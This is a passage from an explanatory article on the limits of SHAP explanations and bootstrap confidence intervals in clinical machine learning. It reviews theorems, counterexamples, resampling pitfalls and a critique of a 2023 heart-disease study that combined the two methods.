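The least favourable models might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average case. They took models of the form ax<sup>n</sup> − x, drew a at random from a standard normal distribution, and calculated how often the SHAP value at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the model's slope there. This happened between 25% and 50% of the time, depending on n and the background data. For example, if n is 2 and the background values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a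 − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained neural networks on five public tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, credit applications and the age of abalone, and on three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded whether the prediction rose or fell, and whether it moved much. Guesses about these changes based on SHAP values were close to random in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods that examine the model only near the case in question, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. None of the datasets was clinical and none of the models was a tree ensemble, so we can't infer from these experiments how often SHAP would mislead readers of a typical clinical paper.

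Medical researchers do make the kind of inference that the theorems rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and others concluded from Shapley values close to zero that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues show that values near zero are not enough to establish this conclusion, but not that it was false.

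The theorems do not apply to linear models, where SHAP does recover how the model responds to each feature. For other models, the most direct way to find this out is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works well if the prediction cannot change too abruptly. With the feature and the prediction both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a prediction that changes no faster than the feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a one-point effect within 5% of the feature's range from five runs. Changing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. The predictions of tree ensembles do change abruptly, but only at split points, so testing one value between each pair of neighbouring split points covers a feature's whole range for a given patient.

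### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé, who use formal logic to explain predictions, make a harsher critique. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep the patient's values, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

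Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. With the outputs rescaled to look like risks, and with medical names for the features, it becomes this classifier:

| Angina | Low heart rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.10 |

All four combinations are equally common, and the patient has both angina and a low heart rate. Because he has angina, the model predicts 0.40 whatever his heart rate, so angina is relevant and heart rate is irrelevant. The average prediction is 0.35. It rises to 0.40 if only his angina is known and to 0.45 if only his low heart rate is known. Angina therefore contributes +0.05 when it is added first and −0.05 when it is added second, and its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. Low heart rate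 contributes +0.10 when added first and 0 when added second, so the irrelevant feature has a SHAP value of +0.05, which is the entire difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows that a general version of this model can give the irrelevant feature any SHAP value while the relevant one stays at zero. As in the potassium table, changing the predictions for other patients produces this result. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples whose output changes smoothly, so the problem is not limited to models with sudden steps.

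To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 yes/no rules that use four yes/no features and do not always give the same answer. In 61.72% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This happened in only about 10% of all individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16%.

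In a clinical version of one of those extreme cases, a rule flags patients who are not taking a certain drug and have exactly one abnormal result out of three. A patient who is not taking the drug and has three normal results is not flagged, and taking the drug would not change that. Yet not taking it has a SHAP value of +0.17, while each normal result has −0.12. Patients off the drug are twice as likely to be flagged as patients in general, and the SHAP value reflects this higher rate even though it has no bearing on whether this patient is flagged.

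The 2023 paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that rules with any number of features can have the same problem. But clinical classifiers are not random logical rules, and real patients do not have every combination of features equally often, so these counts do not measure how often a SHAP chart in a medical journal puts an irrelevant feature first.

Another reply to the examples is that relevance concerns what guarantees this patient's prediction, whereas SHAP compares him with everyone in the background data. In the two-feature example, the classifier predicts a risk of either 0.50 or 0.10 for patients without angina, depending on their heart rate. The SHAP value for heart rate correctly reflects that difference. The examples do refute a common reading of SHAP charts, in which the longest bar marks the feature that this prediction depended on most.

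*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to Shapley's rule, which the critics had earlier blamed. Létoffé and colleagues propose a new v that equals 1 for any group of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other group. In the two-feature example, angina then gets 1 and heart rate gets 0. This fixes the ranking, but the new values are not in percentage points of risk. They are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. And if the model predicts a risk instead of a label, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

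Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the new definition with those from the standard SHAP software. Average agreement ranged from less than 0.1 to 0.84 across ten datasets, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical rankings. The new method respects relevance by design, so this comparison shows how much the ranking depends on v, not which ranking is more useful to a doctor.

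Another possible fix is to give credit to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credit given to single features cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but that credit given to whole groups can.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which Satyapriya Krishna and others named the disagreement problem in 2022. Three methods disagree even about the potassium classifier. SHAP gives the patient's low potassium a value of 0. The straight-line summary suggests that raising her potassium would raise her predicted risk, but running the model again with normal potassium lowers it by 20 points.

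*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, including LIME and three versions of SHAP, on tree models trained on 24 artificial datasets and four real ones. Two of the real datasets were medical, one on heart disease (303 patients) and one on cervical cancer (858 patients). The methods gave clearly different importance scores to the same features, and sometimes differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

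The artificial datasets let Ayad and colleagues compare the explanations with a known answer. In half of these datasets, the outcome depends equally on two features, but the SHAP methods still gave one of them more importance. The trained models did not always weight the two features equally either. One random forest had an accuracy of 85% and built-in importance scores of 69% and 31%. An explanation that gives the first feature more importance may describe that forest accurately, even though it describes the data poorly.

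In the other half of the datasets, only the first feature determines the outcome. Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of the second feature equal to its correlation with the first. This standard is close to the idea behind conditional SHAP, so anyone who prefers interventional SHAP would score the same results differently.

If two programs estimate the same SHAP values from the same background data and disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. If the methods measure different things, both can be right, and the reader needs to know which measurement matters. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods measure what the reader wants to know either. For example, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP can both give low potassium a value of zero.

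### SHAP as a debugging tool

SHAP is more reliable when developers use it to look for mistakes. A feature that the model ignores has an interventional SHAP value of zero. If the value differs from zero by more than sampling error can explain, the model must be using the feature somewhere. But the model may still use a feature whose value is zero for one patient, as the potassium example shows, so developers need to look at the values for many patients.

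A SHAP chart can expose a data leak, an input that gives away the answer. For example, a model for predicting sepsis might rely on an antibiotic that doctors prescribe only once they suspect sepsis. If the antibiotic tops the chart, somebody will probably ask when the hospital recorded it. A chart could have prompted a similar question about the model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

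Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP can help start such investigations but doubt that it can settle them. A leak and a good early warning can both rank high, so a developer has to check the timestamps or find out how the data were collected to tell them apart.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues reported a discovery of this kind in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They used SHAP to divide the errors, rather than the predictions, of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take among its features, and plotted the results over time. The plot for general anaesthesia had a spike caused by a temporary corruption of the hospital's data that nobody had noticed. They also deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was obvious in the SHAP plot for one of the rooms but invisible in the model's overall error. The method requires knowing how long each procedure actually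 took. An ordinary SHAP chart of the predictions doesn't use that information, so it might have missed both problems.

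## What bootstrap resampling measures

Even a correct explanation may be unstable, because it depends on which patients the researchers happened to enrol. They can rarely recruit a second cohort to see what would change, so they use the bootstrap to imitate one.

### How the bootstrap works

Suppose a study has 200 patients whose ages average 58, with a standard deviation of 10 years. To estimate how far that average might be from the average of all such patients, a researcher can take these steps:

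1. Draw one patient at random, copy the record into a new dataset, and return the patient to the pool.
2. Repeat until the new dataset, the resample, has 200 records.
3. Calculate the average age in the resample.
4. Make 1,000 or more resamples in the same way and see how much their averages vary.

The standard deviation of the averages will be about 0.71 years. This estimates the standard error, which is the typical distance between a cohort's average and the true average. The middle 95% of the averages, from about 56.6 to 59.4 years, form a percentile interval, a common type of confidence interval.

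The bootstrap works because the cohort resembles the population it came from. Ages that are common in the population are common in the cohort, so drawing from the cohort is similar to drawing from the population. How much the resamples differ from the cohort is therefore an estimate of how much the cohort is likely to differ from the population. For an average, the formula 10/√200 gives the same 0.71 without resampling. The bootstrap also works for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature in a gradient boosting model.

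When 200 patients are drawn with replacement from a cohort of 200, the chance of missing a particular patient is (1 − 1/200)<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct patients, some of them more than once. This share is nearly the same for any cohort of reasonable size.

A bootstrap should draw independent units. Silva, Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Zoonotic Sporotrichosis in Fortaleza, Brazil*, tried to predict which of 239 cats had a fungal infection. Cats from one neighbourhood share many risks, so the researchers drew whole neighbourhoods instead of single cats. For the same reason, if a hospital dataset has several visits per patient, the bootstrap should draw patients rather than visits.

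Bootstrap resampling also needs care when the outcome is rare. *Machine Learning Identifies High-Risk Suicide Profiles in a Population-Based Forensic Registry* analyzed 395 cases, of which only 23 had the outcome. An ordinary resample could easily contain 15 or 30 of these, so the researchers resampled each outcome group separately to keep the number at 23. Even then, each resample would include only about 15 different people from the 23, some of them more than once. The researchers decided against SHAP, partly because explanations based on 23 events would look more precise than the data could support.

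### What can vary between runs

Researchers who write only "We used the bootstrap" could have varied any of at least five things, and varying each one measures a different uncertainty.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patients summarised | The trained model | Chance in which patients the SHAP chart averages over |
| Training patients | The algorithm | How much the model depends on who was enrolled |
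| Background data | The model and the patient explained | Chance in the choice of reference patients |
| Random seed | All the data | Chance steps in training or in estimating SHAP values |
| Training/test split | The cohort | Chance in how the researchers divided their patients |

*Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?* refitted a random forest on 200 resamples of the training set and evaluated every version on the same test set, so only the training patients varied. The study's Indian cohort was eight times as large as its Japanese cohort of 70 people. To test whether size alone could explain why the two countries' models ranked features differently, the researchers drew 300 random subsamples of 70 people from the Indian cohort and checked whether the Japanese results fell within the range these produced.

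Merrick and Taly show that an interventional SHAP value is the average of simpler values, each of which compares the patient with a single background patient. Its standard error is therefore the standard deviation of those simpler values divided by the square root of their number. If the comparisons with 100 background patients have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√100 = 0.02. This measures the chance variation from sampling one reference group. It does not include the larger changes that can come from choosing a different group.

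*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of fracture patients, varied how patients were split between training and testing. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the patients into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. They repeated this ten times, calculated SHAP values only for the held-out patients, and counted how often each feature was in the top five across the 50 models.

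### Keeping the model or training it again

The most important choice is whether to retrain the model. A fixed-model bootstrap keeps one trained model and resamples only the patients being summarised, while a refitting bootstrap trains the model again on every resample. The two methods can give different results.

In a hypothetical logistic regression trained on 200 patients, half of them with the disease, one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Because the model is linear, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is its weight times the patients' average distance from the feature's mean. If the feature is normally distributed, that distance is about 0.8, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in log-odds.

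A fixed-model bootstrap varies only the average distance, which can be estimated quite precisely from 200 patients, so the 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.44. A refitting bootstrap also varies the weight, which has a standard error of about 0.15 in a cohort this size, so the interval becomes about 0.16 to 0.64, nearly six times as wide. Someone who wants to know what other researchers would find with other patients needs the wider interval.

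Silva and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the AUROC from 5,000 bootstrap resamples. They did not refit the models, and they state that the intervals therefore do not capture the full variability of model development. A random forest predicting infection in individual cats had an estimated AUROC of 0.470, with an interval of 0.386 to 0.555, so it did no better than chance. Researchers can still calculate SHAP values for such a model, and Silva and colleagues warn that even a stable SHAP ranking does not show that a model is useful.

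Ratajczak, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026), in *Intracardiac thrombus formations despite continuous oral anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation patients*, trained three tree-based models to recognise clots, or blood close to clotting, in the hearts of 149 patients. They used 1,000 resamples to calculate 95% intervals for mean absolute SHAP, but did not say whether they refitted the models, so a reader cannot tell which of the two uncertainties the intervals measure. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, drew 100 resamples of 165 children and calculated SHAP values for their best model. They called the rankings robust, but did not mention refitting either.

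*Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, on repeat knee injuries, refitted its model on 500 resamples and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three and top five. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, on patients with diabetes, used 100 resamples, counted how often each feature ranked in the top ten, and concluded that its explanations were "transparent and reproducible". This procedure tests whether a ranking depends on a few patients, but it cannot show that the ranking would hold at another hospital, because each study drew all its resamples from a single dataset.

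A bootstrap that refits the model measures uncertainty only from the steps that the researchers repeat on each resample. If they chose the features and tuned the settings once, on the full cohort, the intervals leave out the uncertainty in those choices. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists model selection as a source of uncertainty, alongside training and the calculation of the importance scores.

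The order of resampling and splitting also matters. If a researcher resamples first and then sets aside 20% of the records for testing, about 55% of the test records will have an identical copy in the training set, and the model will look better than it is. It is safer to split first, or to test each model on the 37% of patients left out of its resample.

Because refitting can be slow, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes calculating a range for each SHAP value without retraining. Values with wider ranges tended to vary more under a refitting bootstrap, so the method could flag values worth checking. But the test used rank correlation, which cannot show that the ranges are the right width.

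### Repeated random splits vary too little

Many studies use repeated random splitting instead of the bootstrap. They calculate a result on a random 70% of the patients, then on another random 70%, and so on. The standard deviation of these results underestimates the standard error because the subsets overlap heavily, and none can differ from the full cohort as much as a new cohort could.

For an average, the shortfall is easy to calculate. When a researcher draws m of n patients without replacement, the variance of their average is

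(s²/m) × (1 − m/n)

where s is the standard deviation among patients. If m is 0.7n, this equals (0.3/0.7) × s²/n, or 0.43 × s²/n. The squared standard error of the full cohort's average is s²/n, so the spread over the subsets is √0.43, or about 0.65, of the standard error. In the age example it would be 0.46 years instead of 0.71. With 80% subsets the ratio is 0.50, and with 90% subsets it is 0.33.

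Dividing the spread by 0.65 corrects the error for an average, including the mean absolute SHAP value of a fixed model. The correction is only approximate if the researchers retrain the model on each subset. It does not work for a feature's rank, because a rank can stay the same over many subsets and then jump.

Some analysts make the error worse by treating the runs as independent and dividing the supposed standard error by the square root of the number of runs. With 100 runs, this makes it another ten times smaller, even though the number of patients has not changed.

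Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed for this problem. If S² is the variance between k refitted models, the naive variance of their average is S²/k. The correction replaces it with

(1/k + n<sub>test</sub>/n<sub>train</sub>) × S²

With 15 refits and a 70/30 split, the correction raises the factor from 0.067 to 0.495 and makes the interval 2.7 times as wide. With 100 refits, the corrected interval is 6.6 times as wide as the uncorrected one. In simulations with 1,000 cases per dataset, repeated 1,000 times, Golchian and Wright found that uncorrected 95% intervals generally contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The correction helped, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

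Cross-validation has the same problem. The suicide study did not use it to compute confidence intervals because the training sets for any two folds shared about 90% of their data.

### The range grows with the number of runs

Some papers report the lowest and highest result over all runs. This looks like a confidence interval, but it gets wider as the researcher adds runs. For results that follow a normal distribution, the expected distance from lowest to highest is:

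| Runs | Expected range, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 |

A 95% interval is 3.9 standard deviations wide however many bootstrap runs there are; adding runs only makes the estimates of its endpoints more precise. The range from the lowest to the highest result matches that width at about 25 runs, but is nearly 30% wider at 100 and almost twice as wide at 10,000.

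If the runs are random 70% subsets, the two errors partly cancel. The range over 100 subsets is about 5.0 × 0.65 = 3.3 standard errors, which is narrower than a 95% interval, but over 10,000 subsets it grows to 5.0 standard errors, which is wider. The patients are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of subsets.

Silva and colleagues reported the lowest and highest SHAP rank of each feature across five folds, and said they did not treat these as confidence intervals. A range used this way is a reasonable description of the runs.

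### Mean absolute SHAP cannot be negative

A confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP that excludes zero is not evidence of a real effect, although readers often interpret it that way. The measure ignores signs, so it is zero only if the feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every patient.

Suppose an overfitted classifier makes slight use of the last digit of the hospital number, which has nothing to do with the disease. Over 165 patients, the number in each of Coppola and colleagues' resamples, the digit's SHAP values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The interval for its mean absolute SHAP follows in three steps:

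- The average size of the values is 0.05 × √(2/π) = 0.040.
- The standard deviation of their sizes is 0.05 × √(1 − 2/π) = 0.030.
- The standard error is 0.030/√165 = 0.0023, so the 95% interval is about 0.035 to 0.045.

The interval is far from zero even though the digit is useless. Averaging the same model's SHAP values over 10,000 patients would give an interval of 0.0393 to 0.0405, which looks even more convincing. The interval correctly shows that the model uses the digit, but it does not measure whether the digit helps to predict disease.

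Refitting the model on each bootstrap resample does not solve this. One refitted model may predict a higher risk for high digits and another a lower risk, but mean absolute SHAP is positive for both, so the effects do not cancel out when averaged.

One solution is to find out how large the measure gets by chance. Researchers can add columns of random numbers to the data and see whether the real features rank clearly above them. They can also shuffle the outcomes among the patients, retrain the model and recalculate the importance scores, repeating this many times. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* describes a shuffling method of this kind, PIMP, for a different importance score, and the approach works equally well for mean absolute SHAP.

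Another solution is a measure that can go below zero. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, use a relative of SHAP that divides up the model's accuracy instead of its predictions. For a linear regression with weight β on feature X and outcome Y, the feature's importance is

2β × Cov(Y, X) − β² × Var(X)

Suppose a model's only feature is useless, has a variance of 1 and received a weight of 0.1 by chance. In the training data, its covariance with the outcome is also 0.1, so its importance is 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01. In new patients, the covariance is about 0 and the importance is about −0.01, because using the feature makes the predictions worse. This is why Johnsen and colleagues insist on independent test data. They then resample patients, keeping each patient's features and outcome together, and the interval for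 a useless feature can include zero.

Even valid intervals mislead if there are many of them. Among 40 useless features, about two will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. In their paper on *xplainfi*, a software package for feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) recommend correcting for the number of features tested.

### Intervals for the disease instead of the model

Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance score can describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the true relationship between features and outcome in the population. A fixed-model bootstrap addresses the fitted model, and a refitting bootstrap addresses the algorithm. Neither is enough to support a claim about the population, because an algorithm can make the same mistake on every resample.

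In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) study the SHAP values of the population's true risk function, which gives the real probability of disease for every combination of features. They say nobody had previously found a way to construct valid confidence intervals for the mean absolute value of these SHAP values.

A plug-in estimate is made by training a model, treating it as the true risk function and averaging its absolute SHAP values. Its confidence interval is unreliable because the model's errors carry over into the average. Suppose the model's typical error shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/3</sup>, where n is the number of patients, a plausible rate for a flexible model. Ignoring constants, 1,000 patients leave an error of about 0.1, while the random error that determines the interval's width is 1/√1,000,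 or about 0.03. With a million patients the two are 0.01 and 0.001, so the interval misses the true value by even more relative to its width.

Whitehouse and colleagues add corrections that cancel most of the model's error. The method is easiest to follow for the mean squared SHAP. For each pair of patients, one to explain and one as background, they calculate

φ(X)² + 2φ(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′) × [Y′ − μ(X′)]

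and average the results over all pairs. X is the patient being explained and X′ is the background patient. φ(X) is an estimate of X's SHAP value, and ψ(X, X′) is the value calculated from the risk model with X′ as the only background patient. μ(X′) is the predicted risk of X′, and Y′ is 1 if X′ has the disease and 0 otherwise. α is a weight that the researchers must also estimate.

Suppose a patient's true SHAP value is 0.20 but the estimate is 0.15. The plug-in term is 0.15² = 0.0225, below the true value of 0.04. If the risk model is accurate, ψ averages 0.20 over the background patients, and the second term adds 2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.015. The total is then 0.0375, which leaves an error of 0.0025, the square of the original error of 0.05. The last term similarly corrects for errors in the risk model by comparing its predictions with the patients' outcomes. With 1,000 patients, squaring reduces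 the error of 0.1 to 0.01, which is smaller than the random error of 0.03.

Mean absolute SHAP is harder to correct because the absolute value function has a corner at zero, where this type of correction does not work. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). With β = 100, a SHAP value of 0.05 hardly changes, but 0.005 becomes 0.0023. As the cohort grows, β must increase fast enough for this distortion to disappear but slowly enough for the corrections to keep working.

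The result depends on several assumptions:

- One set of patients supplies the models and weights, and a separate set supplies the final estimate.
- The models become accurate quickly enough as the cohort grows. The requirement is stricter for mean absolute SHAP than for mean squared SHAP.
- Any mixture of one patient's features with another's could occur in a real patient. A dataset that includes both sex and pregnancy violates this.
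- The true SHAP values do not cluster too densely just above or below zero, although any number of them may be exactly zero.

These conditions are for large samples, and the theorem gives no minimum number of patients, so it offers little reassurance with 165 patients split into two sets.

Features whose true SHAP value is zero for everyone need special treatment here too, because their estimated variance shrinks towards zero and the usual argument for the interval no longer holds. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the variance, which makes some intervals wider than necessary but keeps them valid. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), which studies the features that predict who benefits from a treatment, uses the bootstrap to construct valid confidence sets for Shapley values. However, it resamples the terms of an estimate without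 refitting a model each time.

### RuleSHAP

Bayesian methods offer another way to measure uncertainty. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's possible weights, and update it with the data. Researchers can then draw many sets of weights from the updated distribution and calculate SHAP values for each set, which gives a range of values for every patient. The middle 95% of these values is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the SHAP value if the model and the prior are right.

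Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) developed a method of this kind, RuleSHAP, in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*. Its model adds up linear effects and yes/no rules taken from a random forest, such as "over 52 and female". The prior pulls most weights strongly towards zero but allows a few to stay large.

Each tree in a random forest learns from a bootstrap sample containing about 63% of the patients, so its rules fit those patients well by design. Using the same patients to estimate the rules' weights then makes the rules seem more certain than they are. RuleSHAP reduces this problem by growing the final forest on simulated outcomes. These are an earlier forest's predictions for patients its trees had not seen, with random noise added.

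RuleSHAP puts intervals on individual SHAP values, which can be positive or negative, so an interval can include zero. Spadaccini and colleagues rejected an older importance score for rule-based models partly because testing it against zero, a value at the edge of its possible range, was a problem.

RuleSHAP was tested on simulated datasets of 500, 1,000 and 3,000 cases, with 100 datasets of each size. Five of the ten features affected the outcome. RuleSHAP flagged those five more often than two other Bayesian methods, BART and HorseRule, and flagged the other five less often. It was also applied to data on 10,000 people from HELIUS, a Dutch health study, with four columns of random numbers added. None of these columns had a significant effect on predicted blood pressure or cholesterol. RuleSHAP also found that age affects cholesterol differently in men and women, especially above age 52.

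Because RuleSHAP is conservative, it can miss real effects in small datasets. In another simulation, it missed a U-shaped effect when there were few cases. HorseRule and an ordinary random forest recovered more of that effect but also found effects for useless features. Potassium has a U-shaped relationship with the outcome in the earlier example, so a small clinical study using RuleSHAP could miss something important. RuleSHAP also explains only its own model, so a hospital that already uses an XGBoost classifier cannot use it to put intervals on that classifier's SHAP values.

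### Errors that every resample shares

Bootstrap resampling draws only from the records researchers already have, so if those records come from an unrepresentative group, every resample does too. Ratajczak and colleagues matched patients with and without clots on age and sex to look for other predictors, so age had little chance of ranking high in any of their 1,000 resamples, although it is one of the strongest risk factors for stroke in these patients. They also excluded everyone without a usable heart tracing in normal rhythm, and acknowledge that this may have biased the selection.

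In the cat study, the authorities at first tested only animals that owners or vets reported. From 2025 they also searched house to house, starting in the neighbourhoods where demand for care had risen. A feature that predicts a confirmed case may therefore partly predict where people looked for cases. Bootstrap resampling cannot correct for this, because it draws neighbourhoods at random from the same data and cannot add cats that nobody tested.

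Coding errors also persist across bootstrap resamples. Suppose one clinic records creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and another in micromoles per litre, which gives numbers about 88 times as large. The creatinine value then indicates which clinic a patient attended. If one clinic treats sicker patients, creatinine will get large SHAP values across resamples.

Filling in missing values badly can have a similar effect. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 wines and replaced each with its column's average. A model's error in predicting wine quality rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, came out far too low, even with 15 refits and the corrected intervals.

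A missing confounder, something that affects both a feature and the outcome, is harder to notice. Doctors give beta blockers, which slow the heart, to many patients with suspected heart disease. If the dataset does not record the drug, some patients will have a low maximum heart rate because their doctors already suspected disease, and the importance the classifier assigns to heart rate will partly reflect the doctors' judgement. This confounding will be present in every resample, and a cohort ten times as large would narrow the interval without removing it.

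## The 2023 heart disease study that combined the two methods

In February 2023, Alexander and Samuel Huang proposed using SHAP and the bootstrap together as a general framework for medical machine learning. Huang and Huang (2023), in *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations*, tried it out on 918 patients, 508 of them with heart disease. The framework has four steps:

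1. Split the patients at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, train several algorithms and record how well each one does. Repeat this 10,000 times.
2. Choose the algorithm with the best median results, and see how much its gain for each feature varies between runs.
3. Pick a random seed with results near the middle of those distributions, and calculate SHAP values for the model it produces.
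4. Have clinicians judge whether the SHAP plots agree with what cardiologists already know.

Huang and Huang compared XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network and adaptive boosting, an older method that trains each new tree with more weight on the patients that earlier trees misclassified. The classifiers used eight features: age, sex, resting blood pressure, cholesterol, fasting blood sugar, resting electrocardiogram, maximum heart rate and angina.

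They chose XGBoost, which had a median AUROC of 0.87. In 90% of the runs its AUROC was between 0.828 and 0.906, and the lowest and highest values were 0.771 and 0.947. Gain varied too:

| Feature | Median gain | 5th to 95th percentile | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 0.334 | 0.288 to 0.383 | 0.225 to 0.456 |
| Cholesterol | 0.240 | 0.209 to 0.269 | 0.148 to 0.326 |
| Maximum heart rate | 0.139 | 0.114 to 0.165 | 0.081 to 0.201 |
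| Age | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.124 | 0.059 to 0.156 |
| Resting blood pressure | 0.069 | 0.051 to 0.087 | 0.027 to 0.109 |
| Sex | 0.049 | 0.038 to 0.062 | 0.026 to 0.082 |
| Fasting blood sugar | 0.043 | 0.029 to 0.063 | 0.007 to 0.142 |
| Resting electrocardiogram | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.029 | 0.003 to 0.043 |

Some of the published figures conflict. For example, XGBoost's sensitivity ranges from 0.632 to 0.939 in the abstract but from 0.678 to 0.906 in the results table.

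### What the 10,000 runs show

Huang and Huang are right that a single random split can mislead. Two teams with the same patients, features and algorithm could publish AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.90 just because their software divided the patients differently. A researcher who tried 20 random seeds and reported only the best result could expect an AUROC of about 0.91 from a model that typically scores 0.87. Reporting the results of many splits, as Huang and Huang recommend, makes such selection much harder.

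The range from lowest to highest is less informative because it grows with the number of runs. The AUROC range is 0.176, or 7.7 standard deviations, as expected from 10,000 runs.

The spread in AUROC across the 10,000 models could come mostly from the small test sets, so it does not show that the models were very different from each other. Each test set had only about 275 patients. By a standard formula, the AUROC of a single fixed model would have a standard error of about 0.021 across test sets of that size, which is close to the standard deviation of 0.023 over the runs.

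The evidence that XGBoost outperformed the other algorithms is weak. The median AUROCs were 0.870 for XGBoost, 0.865 for adaptive boosting, 0.863 for the random forest and 0.862 for the neural network, so the gap between the highest and lowest was about a third of a standard deviation. XGBoost could still have been reliably better by a small margin if it beat the others on nearly every split. Huang and Huang did not report the differences between algorithms on each split, which would show whether it did.

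Their companion paper from April 2023, *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning* (Huang and Huang, 2023), repeats the comparison on the same data. The neural network moves from last place to second, with a median of 0.866 against 0.867 for XGBoost. Random variation in the splits should change a median over 10,000 runs by only about 0.0003, so something else probably differed between the two papers, such as the models' settings.

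### The SHAP plots come from one model

Huang and Huang call their procedure a bootstrap, but they describe it as varying the 70:30 training and test sets, and the companion paper describes it as permuting them. Neither paper mentions drawing patients with replacement. From these descriptions, the procedure appears to be repeated random splitting, which understates the uncertainty in gain. The rough correction from the previous section would raise the standard deviation of angina's gain from 0.029 to about 0.045.

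A bigger problem is that the study did not apply the resampling to SHAP. The 10,000 runs produced accuracy figures and gain, while the SHAP plots describe only the model from the central seed. Choosing a central seed is a sensible way to avoid an obviously unusual model, but gain and SHAP measure different things, so a model with typical gain can have untypical SHAP values. Calculating SHAP values in every run would have shown how much they vary, but the study provides no such estimate.

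The main SHAP figure shows separate plots for angina, sex and maximum heart rate. Having angina, being male and having a low maximum heart rate all raise the model's predicted risk. Huang and Huang note that this agrees with the simple statistical tests they ran on the same patients. The agreement is weak support, because an error in the records would affect both the tests and the model.

Medical knowledge from outside the dataset is a better standard, and the study also recommends using it. If a feature's effect contradicts the literature, it advises researchers to look for a new interpretation or for confounders. Cholesterol, which ranked second by gain, warranted this follow-up. High cholesterol is an established risk factor, but the table of patient characteristics gives a mean of 176 mg/dl in patients with heart disease and 227 in those without. The SHAP plot for cholesterol is in the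 supplement, and the discussion does not mention the contradiction.

### Where the patients came from

Huang and Huang attribute the data to the "England National Health Services Heart Disease Prediction Cohort". They say the dataset comes with an R package, which the companion paper identifies as MLDataR. The package manual, MLDataR's *Heart disease dataset*, gives the source only as "Collected by Gary Hutson", in December 2021, and does not name an NHS cohort.

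The package does have NHS connections. In *MLDataR*, an introduction to the package, Hutson writes about expanding it with the NHS-R community. According to MLDataR's user guide, a different dataset, on long hospital stays, was based on real NHS data. Huang and Huang may have assumed that the heart data also came from the NHS, but that is a guess.

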